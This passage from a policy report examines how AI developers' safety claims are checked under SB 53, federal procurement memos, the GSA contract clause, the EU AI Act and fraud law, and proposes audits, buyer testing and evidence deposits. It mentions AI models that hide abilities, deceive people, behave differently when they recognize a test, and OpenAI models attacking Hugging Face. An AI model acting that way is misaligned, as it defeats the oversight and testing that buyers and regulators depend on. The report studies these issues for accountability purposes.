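In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

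OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself require the extra safeguards, and that it had explained this in the safety report it released with the model.

This is an allegation, and the reply may well be right about what OpenAI meant. But the case shows a weakness in the law. An AI developer writes its own framework, so it can clarify an ambiguous passage on the day it releases the model in question. A defense contractor that misreads NIST SP 800-171 can't settle the matter by explaining what the standard was meant to say, because NIST wrote it. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was unclear what would count as a violation.

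SB 53's limits became more apparent in July 2026, when OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI tools. KQED described the attack as having slipped past the law, possibly because lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

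Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI face similar duties. They must send each update of their framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days and explain how and why it changed. Zhu argues that a company can meet both sets of rules with a general explanation, without ever listing the commitments it weakened. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take developers little work, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions.

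### The 2026 White House commitments

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees, Newsday reported. The details were in a separate, unpublished framework. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A confidential check can still catch a dangerous model, but it doesn't help a buyer judge the developer's public claims.

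On September 29, 2026, companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the president. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

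The promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, and an auditor with access to a company's records could see things that Wang and colleagues could not. But the companies will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did when their auditors reported dirty plants as clean. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are also not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors who start before then may have little to measure a developer against except its own framework.

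## AI safety statements in public procurement

Public buyers have started to write AI statements into their contracts, and so far they mostly ask for documents that developers already publish. A system card written for the general public can therefore become part of a government bid.

### What buyers ask for

Two memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the basic federal rules. The earlier one, M-25-22 (April 2025), governs how agencies buy AI. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that suggests text, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*. Agencies may therefore buy some of the AI that officials use every day without getting a safety statement from the vendor.

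OMB's later memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and applies to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Contracts must address two principles: the model should answer factual questions truthfully and be politically neutral. Agencies must also request the developer's acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to complain about biased output. Some of these items bear on safety, though neither principle concerns dangerous misuse.

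An agency that wants more information can ask how the developer trained the model, which outputs the model's filters block, and how the developer tested for bias. OMB wants such requests to stay close to the two principles, so an agency worried about cyberattacks would have to raise that subject itself.

The memo does not require anyone to attest to the model card. The developer writes it, but the bidder may be a reseller or a company that has built the model into a larger product. OMB acknowledges that in those cases, what the agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its mandatory policy for contracting officers in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

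The General Services Administration (GSA) went further in its own AI contract clause. An early draft alarmed vendors, and the law firm Baker Botts read it as barring them from keeping safety restrictions on their models (*GSA's New AI Clause*). GSA revised the text in June, received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued a final version that took effect on October 19, 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

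The final clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. The contractor accepts several duties:

- It must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.
- It must tell the agency within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers worse.
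- It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- It must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and can demonstrate compliance with their attestations and records of its own checks.

A contractor that does not control the model can meet the last duty by collecting the developer's self-attestation. The seven-day duty makes the absence of a notice an unusual kind of claim, because an agency that receives none will assume the guardrails are as strong as before.

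The clause also gives the government the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and to suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contractor must make best efforts to provide tools for testing the system as the agency's own staff use it (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). An agency that tests the model no longer has to take the vendor's word for how it behaves. Without testing, it is in the same position as the federal pension agency, which collected software forms and missed most of the faults in them.

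The Office of the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on March 30, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards on illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order lacks the force of law and leaves existing contracts unchanged. Requiring an explanation is better than requiring only a signature because an official can compare the explanation with what the product does.

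The most formal self-assessment is the one the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, scores credit or decides who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 43 and Annex VI, most providers of these systems check their own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, which include human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. No outside body takes part. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years in case national authorities ask for it. Only a minority of systems are assessed externally, such as some biometric ones and products like medical devices that already need outside approval, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes the Act's assessment as external.

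The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, to as late as December 2027 for the uses above, so a public buyer should not assume that a supplier has already signed. The declaration covers only particular uses, so a general chatbot for office staff would usually fall outside it, as would a claim that the underlying model resists misuse by hackers.

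| Rule | Who makes the statement | Standard | Who checks | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | The vendor, under the contract | Terms the agency writes | The agency | Ordinary contract remedies |
| M-26-04 | The vendor, often passing on the developer's card | Truthfulness and neutrality | The agency, mainly from documents | Termination, and possibly the False Claims Act |
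| GSA clause | The contractor, by accepting the clause | "Reasonable efforts", plus duties to give notice | The agency, which may test the system | Suspension or termination, and possibly the False Claims Act |
| California order | The vendor, by attesting and explaining | Left to the planned certifications | Left to the planned certifications | Left to the planned certifications |
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider, by signing a declaration | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The provider, and national authorities afterward | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

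### One safety statement, taken apart

Suppose a state health agency wants a chatbot for its public website. A software integrator offers one built on another company's model and writes in its bid, "This model was tested for cyber misuse and its safeguards are adequate." Cyber misuse means using the model to help break into computers, for instance by having it write malicious code.

| Part of the claim | What the sentence leaves open | The same part of a 110-control score | Could the buyer re-check it? |
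|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Which release, with which filters and instructions | The security plan describes the network | Partly, if the developer labels every change |
| Test | Which requests, how many, and how many tries at each | The Pentagon publishes the scoring method | Yes, with requests of its own |
| Threshold | What result counts as adequate | 110 points, or 88 for conditional approval | No, because there is no number |
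| Tester | The developer, a firm it paid or a government body | The Pentagon rates its confidence in each kind of score | Yes, by contacting the tester |
| Scope | Only the chatbot's replies, or also the monitoring of users' accounts | Systems that hold the protected information | Partly, since outsiders cannot see the monitoring |
| Later change | Whether the claim survives the next update | A company official affirms compliance every year | Yes, by repeating the test |

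"Was tested" also omits who did the testing. A reader of the bid could easily assume the integrator did it, when the integrator may only have read the developer's card.

The threshold is the hardest part to deal with. If the hypothetical machine shop's owner and a strict assessor disagreed, they would at least be using the same list of controls and published point values, but no comparable standard exists for deciding what counts as "adequate".

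In a hypothetical case, a developer sends its model 500 requests for help with hacking, gets usable help in five cases (1 percent), and considers that rate low enough. An agency then sends 300 requests of its own to the finished chatbot and gets usable help 15 times (5 percent). Chance does not explain the difference, because the true rate for requests like the agency's is probably between 3 and 8 percent.

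The integrator's instructions to the chatbot may have weakened the model's refusals, or the agency may be using a different release from the one the developer tested. The agency's requests may have been harder than the developer's, or the developer may have counted refusals generously. The agency cannot tell from its test which of these explains the difference. It also cannot show that the bid was wrong, because the bid never gave a percentage.

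The 1 percent figure would need explaining too. If a hacker can rephrase a request 100 times and each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the hacker will succeed at least once 63 percent of the time. Banning accounts after the third suspicious request would prevent most of these successes, so the developer might reasonably call its safeguards adequate. But a buyer who tests only the chatbot's replies will not see the bans.

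Adequacy also depends on what the model can do and who will use it. A 5 percent failure rate matters far more if the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems than if it writes poor code. A government team that defends networks has to study real attacks, so it may want weaker refusals than the health agency does.

The integrator could have written a better statement: "On November 10 a firm we paid sent 500 requests to version 3.2, set up as this agency will use it. The model gave usable help with five. We have kept the requests and replies." Each of these sentences is either true or false, and the agency can check most of them. The agency can then decide whether 1 percent is low enough for a public website. Writing this would take the integrator little effort if the test took place as described.

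### Whether fraud law reaches a vague statement

None of the 17 cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act concerned the safety of an AI model. The same tests of falsity, materiality and knowledge would determine whether the Act covers a statement like the integrator's.

The statement "This model was tested" is easier for a prosecutor to challenge because it is a factual claim. It is false if nobody ran the test, and arguably misleading if the developer tested only an earlier release with stronger filters. The Supreme Court's *Escobar* decision allows cases over specific statements that leave out a crucial fact.

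Vague wording also protects a vendor less than it might hope. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies had reported their "usual and customary" drug prices to government health programs and argued that the phrase was ambiguous. The Supreme Court held that a defendant's knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what it actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have thought the phrase meant. If the developer's engineers had written in emails that the safeguards were hopeless, the company could not defend itself by pointing to a more generous meaning of "adequate".

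OMB has also tried to settle in advance whether such statements matter to payment. It tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements in their contracts as material to eligibility and payment, a label that Baker Botts warns could trigger liability under the Act.

The defense has good answers to each of these points. "Adequate" is a judgment, and a vendor's lawyers would certainly cite the SolarWinds ruling on vague boasts, although that was a securities case. Under GSA's clause, the contractor promises "reasonable efforts", so a model's bad behavior does not by itself prove that the contractor broke that promise.

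Under *Escobar*, the government's decision to label a requirement material is relevant but not automatically decisive. OMB's stated purpose for the label is to support terminating a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a problem, which is narrower than fraud enforcement. OMB wants the model card so that agencies can judge truthfulness and neutrality. The government could argue that a false cyber test result in the card is still a false statement in a document labeled material in the contract. The vendor could answer that an agency looking for political bias did not pay because of the cyber results.

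Vendors gain another defense when they disclose weaknesses in system cards. If a card discloses that the model often recognizes tests, and the agency reads the card and still pays, the agency will struggle to argue later that this weakness would have changed its decision. This gives developers a good incentive to disclose bad news, and it means that agencies have to read the cards.

An integrator that honestly repeats a developer's false claim does not know it is false, so the government may have to sue the developer instead. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim, so the developer could be liable, but the government would have to show that the developer knew how others would use its card. This may be easy if the developer supplied the card for the bid and difficult if the integrator downloaded it.

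Fraud law probably covers false statements about tests, versions and results, but rarely applies to a claim that something is "adequate" unless there is evidence that the vendor didn't believe it. Disputes over the boundary can last years, and a contract that requires numbers would avoid most of them.

Vague standards can also harm honest vendors. GSA's clause reserves the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she does not know exactly what the phrase means and that an agency could use it to reject vendors. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called the original neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable.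 If officials cannot define a standard, they cannot prove that a vendor broke it or assure a vendor that it has complied.

### Proposed remedies

Researchers, regulators and buyers have proposed or tried several ways to make such statements more reliable. Each one addresses a different weakness.

| Remedy | The failure it addresses | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits with graded levels | Only the developer has seen the evidence | Changes after the audit, and lenient auditors |
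| Tests by government institutes | The developer chose easy tests | Faults the integrator adds later |
| Random re-checks by buyers | The product behaves differently from the tested model | Anything the buyer cannot see from outside |
| Pooled payment of auditors | The auditor wants to keep the client | Honest mistakes |
| Evidence deposits | Nobody can reconstruct the test later | Evidence the developer left out |
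| Duties to update | The claim was true when made but has lapsed | Changes the vendor considers immaterial |
| Whistleblower protection | Insiders know the claim is false | Mistakes nobody inside has noticed |

#### Graded audits

The fullest proposal for outside audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to unpublished company information. They would examine the company's released products, the models it uses internally, how it protects its systems and how it makes safety decisions.

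The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, outsiders run some tests with limited access and time, which Fortune compares to the external evaluations AI companies already allow. At Level 4, verification is continuous and meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. In an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this level as "treaty-grade" verification, the kind rival governments might require of each other.

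As with the Pentagon's confidence ratings, a higher level means more confidence in the audit's findings, not that the company is safer. Buyers would have to learn not to read Level 3 as a better grade than Level 1.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as the general baseline for the most advanced AI. That is realistic, but Level 1 resembles what companies already permit, so the baseline would mainly give buyers a common name for existing practice. For the health agency's chatbot, a Level 1 audit could confirm that the 500 requests existed, which version received them and how many got through. It probably could not show that the same version was still in use a month later.

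It would also be weak against what Rozenshtein and Brundage call the "Volkswagen problem", since an auditor with a few weeks of access may see only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. Monitoring a sample of real use would help more, but that requires higher-level access and raises privacy questions about users' conversations.

#### Tests by governments and buyers

Government institutes have no client to please and can bring expertise that few agencies have, but they may not test the product that a buyer receives. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without the filters that customers get. The health agency would learn from the result that the safeguards have something serious to prevent, but it would still need to know whether the safeguards in its own chatbot work.

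An agency can check some of a vendor's AI safety claims itself, for much less than it costs the Pentagon to inspect a contractor's network. It can send 300 requests to a chatbot it already uses without visiting anyone or waiting for a paid assessor. If the chatbot gives no harmful help in response, its true rate of harmful help on similar requests is probably below 1 percent. GSA could run the same kind of test for every agency that buys a given product and repeat it at random times.

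The agency should choose new requests each time. A vendor that learns the list can block those 300 requests and nothing else, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes. Zava, who writes about technology contracts, advises buyers to keep control of both the test cases and the method for judging answers. Buyers who rely on a vendor's testing tools have less control. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026, the same day Anthropic planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer using both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a replacement model.

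#### Who pays, and what goes on file

Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would be easier to set up for AI than for defense contractors, because there are only a few leading developers. If agencies spent $500 million a year on language models through GSA's contracts, a 0.2 percent charge would raise $1 million for auditors assigned by GSA. The companies that signed the White House Accord are hiring their own auditors.

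An evidence deposit would require the developer, when it makes a claim, to file its test requests, the model's replies and the exact version name with a neutral party. The file would stay sealed unless a dispute arose. The developer could instead keep the file and give the buyer a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changed the file, the code would no longer match.

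If the developer had deposited its tests, the health agency could settle part of its argument by having someone run the original 500 requests on the finished chatbot. If 1 percent succeeded, the agency's own requests were probably just harder, but if 5 percent did, something had changed between the test and the product. A deposit can't reveal a bad test that the developer never filed, though an employee who remembered the test could report it.

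For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the GSA clause requires contractors to make available a summary of the recorded actions, the sources the system retrieved and any human access, as far as the system keeps such records. Zava quotes the clause's warning that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but the summary would still show an investigator what the agent did.

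#### Updates and insiders

GSA's seven-day notice relies on contractors to report changes, just as the software attestation form relied on vendors to report when their practices lapsed. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If a developer weakens a filter on March 1 and the contractor notices on April 10, the agency may not hear until April 17, after 47 days of use. The duty covers only a "material change that materially increases" bias or has a similar effect, and the contractor is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. A numerical threshold in the contract would help here too. For example, the contractor could promise to give notice whenever the failure rate on an agreed test doubles.

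Replacing a whole model is easier to notice. Before replacing one, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide early access. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement, which would leave time for a 30-day trial if the contractor moved quickly.

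These remedies all rely on people outside the developer, but the people who know that it skipped a test usually work there. Whistleblower laws such as the False Claims Act and SB 53 help them come forward. A buyer can make those laws more useful by asking the developer for specific statements, because an engineer can take a false test date to a lawyer much more easily than a feeling that the safeguards were inadequate.

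### Objections: cost, assessors, secrecy and small vendors

A strong objection to auditing every vendor in depth is that outside audits would cost small vendors a larger share of their revenue. If an audit cost $1 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it, while a vendor with $20 million would spend 5 percent. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several changes in GSA's June draft but asked for lighter compliance burdens and a phased start.

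Most small vendors, however, do not train their own models. An auditor could examine the underlying model once, and every product built on it could use the result, as agencies reuse a FedRAMP file. The small vendor would then be responsible only for what it added, such as instructions, filters and connections to other systems. Those additions can matter a great deal, as in the example where the chatbot failed five times as often as the model, but a vendor or its customer can test them with a few hundred requests.

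The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. Testing an advanced model takes skills that AI companies pay well for, and many experienced people work for the developers or have recently left them, as Brundage did. Fortune describes finding enough qualified auditors as one of the main obstacles to the plan. The Pentagon also cited a shortage of assessors when it suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Requiring audits before there are enough auditors would cause either long delays or superficial audits. Starting with the few developers whose models can do the most damage would keep the number of audits small.

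Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A published list of hacking requests that got past the filters would be a guide for attackers, and OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights. Auditors with secure access can examine the details and publish only their conclusions. But the buyer then relies on a summary again, which is how the customers of SOC 2 firms and the later users of GCC High went wrong. The best protection is probably to combine the summary with the buyer's own tests, since the buyer can send its own requests without either side revealing anything.

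A model with downloadable weights may have no vendor to sign a statement or to sue. PSC said the duties that GSA's June draft would have passed down to developers of such models were unworkable. OMB does not require agencies to apply its memo to a model they obtain under a free, open-source license, though it expects them to examine the model before use. However, an agency that runs such a model on its own computers can test it as often as it likes, knows which version it has, and does not have to worry that the developer will change it.
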